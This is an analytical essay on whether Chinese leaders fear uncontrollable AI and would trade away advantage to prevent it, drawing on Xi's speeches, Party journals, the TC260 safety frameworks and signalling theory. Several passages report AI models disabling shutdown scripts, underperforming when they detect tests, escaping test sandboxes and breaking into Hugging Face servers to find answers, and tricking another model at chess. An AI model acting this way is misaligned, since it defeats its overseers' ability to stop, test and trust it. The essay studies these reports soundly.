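# Whether China Fears Uncontrollable AI, and Whether It Would Give Up Advantage to Prevent It

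## The two claims, and who speaks for Chinese policy

China and the United States build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and people in both countries have warned that such systems could one day escape human control. Western writers who want the two governments to work together to prevent this often quote the Chinese warnings. It is less clear what those warnings establish, as an essay from November 2026 shows.

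Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping human constraints and that AI might come to threaten human survival. In the same essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan also asked governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Eleven days later, the journal's website ran much of the essay as two separate articles, published 25 seconds apart. The survival warning is in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The request for room to experiment is in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a just and equitable global AI governance system together"), which also includes a line about keeping AI always under human control. Someone who quoted only one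 of these articles, even accurately, could make China sound either alarmed about AI or eager to develop it.

Both passages can be sincere, because they concern different claims. The fear claim is that Chinese leaders believe losing control of AI is a serious danger. The priority claim is that they would give up some advantage to reduce that danger. "Advantage" here means the economic, technological or military gain they expect from faster AI development, whether absolute or relative to a rival.

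The priority claim needs to specify how much advantage China would give up and on what conditions. Beijing might hold back a model for a month of extra testing but refuse to stop training larger models for five years, so its willingness to do the first is poor evidence that it would do the second. It might also take either step alone (unilateral restraint), or only if Washington did the same (reciprocal restraint).

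A man who has smoked for thirty years, and whose father died of lung cancer, can fear the disease and still smoke a pack a day. He might pay for a scan every year and beg his children never to start. Nobody who knows him would doubt his fear, but he wants the cigarette more. He may doubt that stopping now would help much, or he may mean to stop next year. Perhaps he would stop if his wife, who also smokes, stopped with him. You can't infer from what he says about cancer that he will quit, or from his smoking that he isn't afraid.

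The two claims can also come apart in the other direction. A family that thinks a house fire very unlikely will still buy a smoke alarm, since the alarm costs so little. In the same way, a government that finds loss of control far-fetched might pay for a small testing laboratory or agree to an emergency phone line with a rival. The priority claim would then be true at a tiny price and the fear claim false. (A government might also accept limits for reasons that have nothing to do with the danger, such as prestige or a wish to slow down whoever is ahead. That would support neither claim.)

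Chinese writers worry about AI but also want to develop it, and they seem to see no conflict between the two. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website in July, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong argued that the right response is by no means to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governance should speed up while development continues. Zhong also faulted the European Union for regulation strict enough to hurt innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

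### Loss of control, and the word *anquan*

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. The AI doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Zhong borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns more and more of the Earth's material into paperclips.

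Zhong's other example is a real incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had relaxed the safety limits but still barred the models from direct access to the internet. The models broke through that barrier, inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and got into its servers to look. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

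Those models crossed a boundary during a test, but full loss of control would take much more. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Axios cited the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that the systems of the time could not cause such a loss of control. So if Chinese leaders fear it, they mostly fear systems that nobody has built yet.

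Chinese leaders also have fears about AI that are easy to mistake for a fear of uncontrollable AI, though a leader could hold them all without ever having thought about an AI that nobody can switch off. In September 2026, Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart. That same week, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reported that Chen warned of an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. In *La grande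 peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) sees China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

The Chinese language makes the confusion easier. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies and from threats to the state), so an English translator has to choose a word each time. Qing Yuan calls the danger to human survival a major *anquan* risk, and later complains about countries that stretch the concept of national *anquan* to cover AI. The word also appears in the Party's standing formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), and in the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

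So an official who calls for stronger AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that resists shutdown, but may equally be thinking of foreign hackers or a chatbot that gives a politically awkward answer. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024) gives reasons to take the political meaning seriously. In it, Rebecca Arcesati describes technical standards meant to stop chatbots from producing politically undesirable information, and Rogier Creemers lists countering threats to "regime integrity" among the main purposes of Chinese risk management. Readers can tell which meaning is intended only from the danger the official goes on to describe.

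### Whose words count

"Chinese leaders" are a few dozen people at most, and they rarely speak off script, so outsiders have to work from published texts, which differ greatly in authority. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, observed in 2026 that information has become much harder to get under Xi Jinping, and that the media of the party-state (the Party and the government bodies it directs) remain crucial sources.

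Xi's speeches carry the most weight, along with the official summaries of meetings of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. They set the wording that everyone below repeats. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. Zhong Yan reproduced the four proposals from that speech a week later, and Qing Yuan did so in November. Ten articles that quote one speech amount to roughly one piece of evidence. The informative part of a lower-ranking text is whatever goes beyond the leader's words, but that part also has the least authority. For example, Qing Yuan quotes Xi elsewhere in the essay, but not in the line about human survival.

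The other senior leaders, such as Premier Li Qiang, rank below Xi, followed by Party journals such as *Qiushi*. A journal article's authority depends largely on its byline. Tsai Wen-hsuan (蔡文軒) explains in *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party") that Party bodies often publish under what looks like a person's name but stands for a writing group. For instance, "Zhong Zuwen" (仲祖文) sounds like an abbreviation of "Central Organisation Department writing group", and Chinese officials know what it stands for.

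Foreign specialists are less sure how much authority such bylines carry. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) says the China scholar Michael Swaine first called the *People's Daily* commentaries signed "Zhong Sheng" "quasi-authoritative", but in a later paper considered them, at best, a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. *Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some readers may take the survival warning as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. That reading is hard to rule out from the byline alone.

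Ministries and regulators rank lower but write the rules that developers have to follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a 2024 safety framework that included a loss-of-control scenario. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that found enforcement by China's AI regulators "selective and uneven", following state or Party mandates. This gives less reason to hope that a regulator would hold Chinese companies to an international agreement. But it also makes the framework slightly better evidence of what leaders think, because a regulator with little independence is unlikely to publish a scenario that its superiors find absurd.

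Documents on a regulator's own website don't all carry the same authority. The expanded framework of 2025 added a principle of preventing loss of control, but The Straits Times reported that the explanation that this meant risks to human survival came from an expert interpretation the regulator posted later. That explanation is best credited to the expert.

State media range from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, to the *Global Times*, a more combative tabloid. In September the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, likewise writes that Beijing dismisses some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. This is decent evidence of how the party-state receives an American proposal, but much weaker evidence against the claim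 that China fears uncontrollable AI, because someone can believe in a danger and still distrust a rival who proposes a remedy.

Company statements mainly reveal the company's own plans. For example, jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which shows Zhipu's ambitions and perhaps what the government lets a company announce.

Scholars rank lowest, although Western audiences hear from them most. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. There is little reason to doubt Zeng's sincerity, but it is hard to infer Xi's beliefs from it. Zeng doesn't set policy, and as The China Project notes, articles by individual scholars lack the authority of commentary that a committee has produced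 or approved. Western organisers also tend to invite Chinese scientists who share their worries, and hear less from those who find the subject silly.

Chinese experts who warn about AI may also be coached. *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), testimony from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, describes propaganda authorities with the power to coordinate with policy experts who often speak to foreign media. The testimony predates Xi's rule and doesn't deal with AI scientists in particular, so it establishes only that the authorities had this power at the time. A simpler and seemingly more serious problem is that scholars sometimes warn in public because the leadership has not listened in private. A forceful public warning is therefore about as consistent with an unconvinced leadership as with a convinced one.

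Scholars' remarks still have some value as evidence, especially when a Party outlet publishes them. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi 2026). Its editors evidently consider the subject fit for discussion, but the opinions are Zeng's.

### The partnership argument

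A partnership argument holds that China's concern about loss of control makes it a workable partner in reducing the risk. Spelled out, it needs something like four premises:

1. Chinese leaders believe that loss of control is a real and serious danger. (This is the fear claim.)
2. The danger crosses borders, so neither China nor the United States can remove it alone.
3. Chinese leaders would therefore give up whatever advantage a particular measure costs them, provided that the United States does its part. (This is the priority claim, and the measure sets the price.)
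4. Each government could check that the other was keeping its word, or would have some other reason to trust it.

The smoker's case casts doubt on the "therefore" in premise 3, but how much doubt depends on the measure. An emergency phone line requires almost no sacrifice, so premise 3 is easy to satisfy and might hold even if premise 1 were false. A halt to training more powerful models could require a large sacrifice, so premise 3 would need separate evidence.

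Published versions tend to offer evidence for premise 1 and assume that premise 3 follows. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues for a deal on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It includes a threat of cyberattacks on data centres that violate the deal, but suggests the threat may prove unnecessary because many top Chinese academics have warned of existential risk and a Central Committee meeting report lists AI beside biohazards and natural disasters. These are reasons to think that somebody in China is worried, but they don't show how much China would give up.

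The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has published a fuller collection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI presents its twelve entries as showing a desire to coordinate. Seven cover officials or official documents, including Xi's July speech. The other five cover scholars and the AI safety institute that some of them lead, and every mention of extinction or "existential" risk comes from those five. The official entries are mostly calls for rules, frameworks and human control. The clearest case of a leader giving something up is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. How much China gave up depends on whether it had ever wanted AI to control them.

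## What it means for a government to fear something sincerely

Most of the official entries in MIRI's collection are only statements, and a government can talk about a danger without believing in it. Weighing the Chinese texts therefore requires a clearer definition of "fear."

### Four levels of concern

Suppose a town lies beside a river. Four different things could be true of its mayor:

- The mayor mentions floods in speeches.
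- The mayor believes that a flood is likely enough to matter.
- The mayor plans for a flood, with an evacuation map and a store of sandbags.
- The risk of a flood moves the mayor's choices. For example, the mayor forbids building on low ground and gives up the tax revenue.

Fear and preparation often go together, but either can exist without the other. A mayor who thinks the river is harmless may still keep an evacuation map because national law requires it. Another may fear a flood but have no money for sandbags.

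The fear claim is about what Chinese leaders believe. Mentioning the danger isn't enough to show that they believe in it, and planning for it is evidence of belief, not belief itself. The priority claim is about their choices, particularly those that require giving something up. The two claims are connected because a belief that never affected any choice, even an easy one, would hardly count as a belief. If sandbags were free and a mayor still ordered none, the townspeople could reasonably doubt that the mayor expected a flood. So if the fear claim is true, we should expect Chinese leaders to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but it remains open whether they would take ones that require a lot.

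A risk can be likely enough to matter without being likely. Someone who sees a 3% chance of losing control of AI within twenty years, and thinks millions could die, has good reason to worry. But someone who puts the chance at one in a billion doesn't believe the risk is likely enough to matter, however gravely they speak about it.

Members of a government may disagree, so the claim that China fears uncontrollable AI is about Xi and the few officials whose agreement a major decision on AI would need. A thousand worried engineers in a ministry can't change policy if Xi thinks their worry is unfounded. The claim is true if these leaders think the danger likely enough to matter and would reason from that belief when they talk among themselves. They don't have to understand the engineering. A leader who worries because trusted scientists worry still believes in the danger, just as most people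 who fear a heart attack trust their doctors and couldn't explain what happens in one.

A government's fears can change when new people take office or when current officials change their minds. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Formal models of this problem usually give each state a fixed "type", meaning hidden characteristics such as its aims, but Patell and Guest object that a state's type changes in the same ways. Even good evidence of what Chinese leaders believed in 2026 may therefore not show what they believe in 2030.

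### Other reasons to issue a warning

A government that didn't believe in the danger could still have good reasons to warn about it. The simplest is that it wants to help write the international rules, and a government that denies there is a problem is unlikely to be included. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute to both early scientific concern and years of strategic positioning, so even there the motives seem mixed.

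Warnings can also appeal to developing countries. Most of them have no leading AI company and some reason to resent a few rich countries deciding what is safe. A Chinese call for countries to control the danger together offers them a say. China can also use warnings to criticise American firms, because as long as the most advanced models are American, any warning about those models is partly about American products.

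Finally, a regulator can use the danger as a pretext for control at home. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The regulator presented them as AI safety standards, but they encode practices that fit the Party's existing control of information.

Chinese observers suspect the United States of similar motives. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a view that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large. A selfish motive is not enough to prove a warning insincere, because by that standard nobody in either country would be sincere about AI, which is hard to believe.

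Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a more general version of this argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong asks why everyone keeps competing over AI when experts at conference after conference agree that it might threaten human survival. Dong argues that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is the greatest, so governments promote whatever definition suits them. The United States emphasises existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthiness, which extends its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong thinks companies do the same when they choose safety tests that favour their own methods.

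Dong doesn't conclude that the risks are imaginary. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality," Dong writes, and adds that the world still needs solid technical research and contingency plans. This seems right, because a government's interests can affect which of many real dangers it publicizes without making any of them less real.

Dong's argument is less convincing as a solution to the puzzle. Two governments could define the risk the same way, fear it equally and still race, because each expects to gain if it keeps going while the other stops. Their competition is therefore weak evidence that their warnings are only strategy.

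China's warnings about uncontrollable AI can be true and sincere even if they serve its interests, but those interests make the warnings weaker evidence. Similarly, a dentist who diagnoses a cavity will earn money by filling it. The cavity is usually there, but the patient has more reason to trust a dentist who finds nothing and sends them home without a bill.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with war. They call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. If a country could stop its neighbour from seizing a province just by announcing that it would fight, it would announce this whether or not it meant to fight, and the neighbour would learn nothing from the announcement.

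A costly signal is an act burdensome enough that a government would be unlikely to take it unless it held the belief or aim it professes. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front for something like mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon admitted that real leaders don't always fit this logic.

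CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI. It counts licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, for example, and public commitments to test models as tied hands. Public commitments probably bind Chinese leaders less than elected ones, since voters can't remove Xi for breaking a promise about AI. Other officials and foreign governments could still hold it against him.

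Fearon mainly studied how states show that they will fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how they can show that they are trustworthy, and discussed Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd found that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model's payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate. If neither does, both get 0, and a state that cooperates alone gets −1. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other does, so it is better off not cooperating whatever the other does.

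Suppose a benign state thinks the other is benign with probability *t*, and expects a benign partner to cooperate and a hostile one to cheat. Its expected payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, if it cooperates, and *t* if it refuses. So it should cooperate only if *t* is more than one half. Two benign states that both put *t* below one half will refuse to cooperate, and each will get nothing.

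Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round with smaller stakes. If those stakes are tiny, a hostile state may cooperate too, in the hope of a bigger gain later, so its cooperation proves little. If they are very large, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. At some level in between, only benign states cooperate, so each state can tell whether the other is benign or hostile. Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Medium stakes did work best, but even then players remained quite unsure about each other, and those who began with less trust cooperated less. The theory seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size.

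Kydd's model fits the priority claim better than the fear claim, because it reveals whether a state would rather cooperate with its rival than exploit it. To learn whether a government is afraid, we need acts that would waste money if it weren't. For instance, it might pay a hundred engineers for five years to work out how to shut down a model that had copied itself onto servers abroad. The government could do this while racing as hard as ever, so it would be good evidence of fear but almost no evidence of restraint.

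Talk can also be evidence. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that a threat can convey information even if making it does the state no direct harm, because the threat may change how other states behave, and the state making it knows this. Something similar might apply to Chinese warnings. When Chinese leaders say that AI could escape control, they give Washington an opening to ask why China won't accept inspections, so a government that didn't believe in the danger would have a small reason to keep quiet.

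### How much a statement proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 200 governments fear loss of control. Of those that fear it, 90 issue a public warning. Of those that don't, 75 issue one anyway, for reasons like those described above. So 90 of the 165 warnings are sincere. Someone who thought a particular government was 50% likely to be afraid should raise that estimate to about 55% after hearing its warning.

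The table adds two other observations, again with invented numbers.

| What an outsider observes | Chance if leaders fear loss of control | Chance if they don't | Belief that they do, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public warning | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| No public warning | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| A funded plan to shut down a runaway model | 40% | 8% | 83% |

The funded plan is much stronger evidence of fear than the warning, even though most frightened governments in the example don't have such a plan. The strength of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the leaders are afraid than if they aren't. The plan is five times as likely if they are afraid, and the warning only 1.2 times as likely. Silence would shift belief more than the warning does, because a frightened government would rarely keep silent.

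If a government is 1.2 times as likely to issue each warning when it is afraid as when it is not, ten independent warnings would together raise the probability that it is afraid from 50% to about 86%. Ten copies of one speech would raise it only to about 55%, because they count as a single warning.

Much of the disagreement about Chinese statements is over the 75% figure, the share of unafraid governments that would issue such a warning anyway. If that share were only 20%, hearing a warning should raise our belief that the government is afraid from 50% to about 82%. For a warning from Xi in person, 75% may be too high. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech of July 2026, describes the speech as the first known time that Xi mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI. China had wanted a say in global AI rules for years before that, so this wish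 evidently didn't produce the warning on its own. Xi's beliefs may have changed, or more capable models may have made the subject hard for any leader to avoid.

### Evidence that discriminates better

Texts that Chinese officials write for one another are better evidence of sincere fear than speeches to foreigners. An instruction to provincial officials does little to win China a seat at a summit, so that is unlikely to be the motive. But a wish for more control at home would explain it rather well, because a regulator seeking more power has to persuade other Chinese officials. Texts published in Chinese aren't private either, since foreign specialists translate many of them. The minutes of closed meetings would be better evidence, but outsiders almost never see them.

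Technical detail is also some evidence of sincerity, because describing how control might fail takes staff and thought. An official who only wants to sound responsible can just say that humans must stay in control. DigiChina sees a hint of such detail in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which may reflect concern about flaws in how developers design models. It adds that Chinese leaders may still not be worried about alignment (whether an AI pursues the goals its makers intended) in the way that foreign safety researchers are.

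Longer technical documents are more detailed but come from less powerful people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the expanded 2025 safety framework as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Leaders may share that understanding, but the framework's detail is mainly evidence of what the experts and advisers think.

A statement that embarrasses Chinese firms is hard to explain as an attack on American ones. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* summarises a report by a Chinese government research institute. The institute's report describes a chess game in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into believing that the rules had changed, made a string of illegal moves and won. It also warns that open-source software makes misuse easier, though open source is, in China Media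 Project's words, "effectively a Chinese AI trademark". Neither example is perfect, because some Chinese readers may have enjoyed the chess story, and misuse by people is a different danger from loss of control.

Spending and emergency planning are probably the best evidence outsiders can hope for, but it matters what the money buys. A testing laboratory could look for models that resist shutdown, or just as easily for chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects. A rehearsal for cutting off a model that is copying itself between data centres has far fewer other uses, so it would be stronger evidence. A government might well hide such a plan, so failing to find one proves much less than finding one would.

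Sceptics also point to precautions that China has not taken. China Media Project reports getting past a model's safeguards in five minutes, while the UK's AI Security Institute found that some of the models it tested took up to seven hours. China Media Project asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails on something so basic, and doubts that Beijing's rhetoric is sincere. This is a fair challenge, since a government that feared AI would be expected to take easy precautions. But these safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model, and a leader could care little about them while worrying a great deal about a model that nobody can switch off. Companies in a hurry may also be to blame for weak safeguards.

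### Officials who repeat a formula

The definition is hard to apply to officials who aren't lying but haven't thought about what they are saying. A deputy director in a provincial bureau might tell a meeting that China must prevent loss of control over AI, repeating a phrase from Xi's speech. If a friend asked in private whether it was true, the deputy director would say yes, of course, and wouldn't be lying.

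The deputy director is sincere in the ordinary sense, but doesn't fear loss of control in the sense that the fear claim requires. The difference would show if officials learned that a model had escaped from a test and was running on somebody else's servers. An official who feared loss of control would want to know whether anyone could still shut it down, while the deputy director might ask which department was responsible and whether the press had heard.

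Outsiders rarely see such a moment, and they can't rely on open disagreement to distinguish officials who believe a formula from those who only recite it. *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (Wang 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". If people can't safely object to a formula, we can learn little about what they believe from their agreement with it.

The same test applies to Xi, who may have taken the phrase from a speechwriter. The phrase would still express a belief if Xi trusted the advisers behind it and would act on their advice. If he approved it as one suitable phrase among many, the claim that China fears uncontrollable AI would be false, even if every official in China repeated the phrase and none of them was lying.

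Even an empty phrase can have effects once a leader has used it. Ministries then have to show that they are acting on it, so they may write plans and hire staff for a danger that nobody at the top has thought about. Some of those staff will read the incident reports and start to worry in earnest, and one of them may eventually brief Xi.

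## What Chinese leaders and regulators have said about losing control of AI

### Xi and the Politburo

On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture on AI to Xi and the rest of the Politburo. The members discussed it, and Xi made a speech. The Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject, and had held only one earlier session on AI, in 2018. Outsiders have to rely on the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated.

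According to Xinhua, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. He wanted laws and ethical rules developed faster, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the session that Chinese leaders had never called AI's risks unprecedented before. They also found it unusual for a summary of such a session to include a whole paragraph on safety.

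Xi didn't name a particular risk, though. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered dangers from the most advanced systems. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in the same forum that the summary doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or even large language models, and that Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition. The unprecedented risks Xi spoke of might include losing control of AI, but he could equally have been thinking of mass unemployment and deepfakes.

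Xi also wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), but the word may not refer to loss of control. Leaders had used the same phrase at the 2018 session, and in the 2025 summary Xi calls for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that don't depend on foreign suppliers. Most of the summary is about how China can win superiority in AI. The session is good evidence that Xi took AI's risks in general seriously enough to order some planning, but almost no evidence about his views on loss of control, which he didn't mention.

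Xi first warned about loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's later forum. On 17 July he applied the idea to AI in particular, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Xi's speech began with questions for humanity, including how people should get along with machines that think. On safety, he said that AI should be a trusted tool and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He repeated the April 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and this time said the purpose was to keep AI always under human control. In the next sentence he objected to countries overstretching national security on AI, probably a reference to American export controls.

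Xi mentions loss of control (失控) near the end. In the official English text, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese text, the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures. Xi treats rapid progress as a given and calls for precautions that keep up with it.

The speech's best-known image compares AI to a thousand-li horse (千里马), which in legend covers a thousand *li*, or about 500 kilometres, in a day. Xi said China was making sure that this horse runs both fast and steadily. The Chinese version of the loss-of-control sentence has AI advancing "a thousand *li* in a day", where the English has only "at a staggering speed", so a Chinese audience could hear it as a warning about the same horse. The next day, a Xinhua commentary said that development needs speed, that steadiness is its foundation, and that a thousand-li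 horse without reins may become a wild horse that humans can't control.

Chinese diplomats had compared AI to a wild horse before Xi's speech. In 2023, according to MIRI, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang's stop button is closer to what this report means by loss of control than anything in Xi's speech. Reins can stop a horse as well as steer it, so a leader who feared losing control of AI might use Xi's image, but so might one who had never considered that risk and only wanted AI to develop quickly and steadily.

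The strongest evidence that Xi believes what he said is that he has said similar things to different audiences. The January session was a closed meeting of officials. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted in DigiChina that Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before Shanghai. Lu wrote that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks on AI or mention it only dutifully. The repetition across several speeches in seven months makes it less likely that a speechwriter just added a fashionable phrase for foreigners.

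Lu also gives a reason to be cautious about taking such statements at face value. When Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority concern. As those models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share the same worries, because a country that wants to lead has to look responsible. But better Chinese models would also make the danger more real to China, so the timing is about as consistent with sincere concern as with strategy.

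In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places, AI application centres for six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he announced nothing to deal with a model that resists shutdown. On the four levels, Xi has clearly mentioned loss of control, and his repeated mentions are moderate evidence that he believes the risk is real. His call for monitoring and emergency systems is an instruction to plan, but it covers every kind of AI risk.

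It is also not entirely clear what the Party means by "human control". Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's theory journal, published the day before the speech, that suggests a broad definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. For example, a judge who always accepts the sentence a computer recommends has not lost control in the sense used here, because the judge could switch the computer off at any time, but a Party theorist might still say that the human had lost control.

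In remarks quoted by MIRI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore until it strikes. He said that with robust rules under the United Nations, AI could be Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than Pandora's box.

Ding blamed the danger on competition between countries, much as people who fear a race to superintelligence do. But Ding never said what the danger was. The remark could describe an accidental war between automated weapons just as well as an AI that nobody could switch off. Ding was also asking a largely foreign audience to support Chinese proposals about who should write the rules, so the remark is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. It shows little more than that a senior leader mentioned a serious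 danger from AI.

### Three versions of a safety framework

Regulators have been much more specific. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes the *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It has published a version every September since 2024, and the framework's treatment of loss of control has changed each time.

The 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* treated loss of control as a future danger. The Straits Times reported that the framework could not rule out an AI that would acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. AGORA, a database of AI rules, records that the framework applies mainly to private companies and not to the government.

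The 2025 version added to the scenario that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again"), an interview by the state broadcaster, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said the 2025 version put more emphasis on secondary risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics.

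TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Research institutes, companies and two bodies that specialise in cyberspace helped draft it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Wen thinks the biggest change in the new version is its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Agents and robots now have their own categories of risk.

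On loss of control, the more important change is that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes things that models have already done. Its box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", based on industry reports, describes models that refused an instruction to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Other models detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to raise their scores, much like the OpenAI models that Zhong Yan described in July.

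The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. In the main text, they say that to finish its task, a model may, among other things, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation. Two years earlier, such unauthorised acquisition had been part of a scenario about future AI. The explanation also sounds less like science fiction now, because a model doesn't need to be self-aware to obstruct the person trying to stop it. It may only be trying to complete its task.

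In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework's general principles include prompt action against risks to human survival, and research towards shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. In the same section, TC260 also calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

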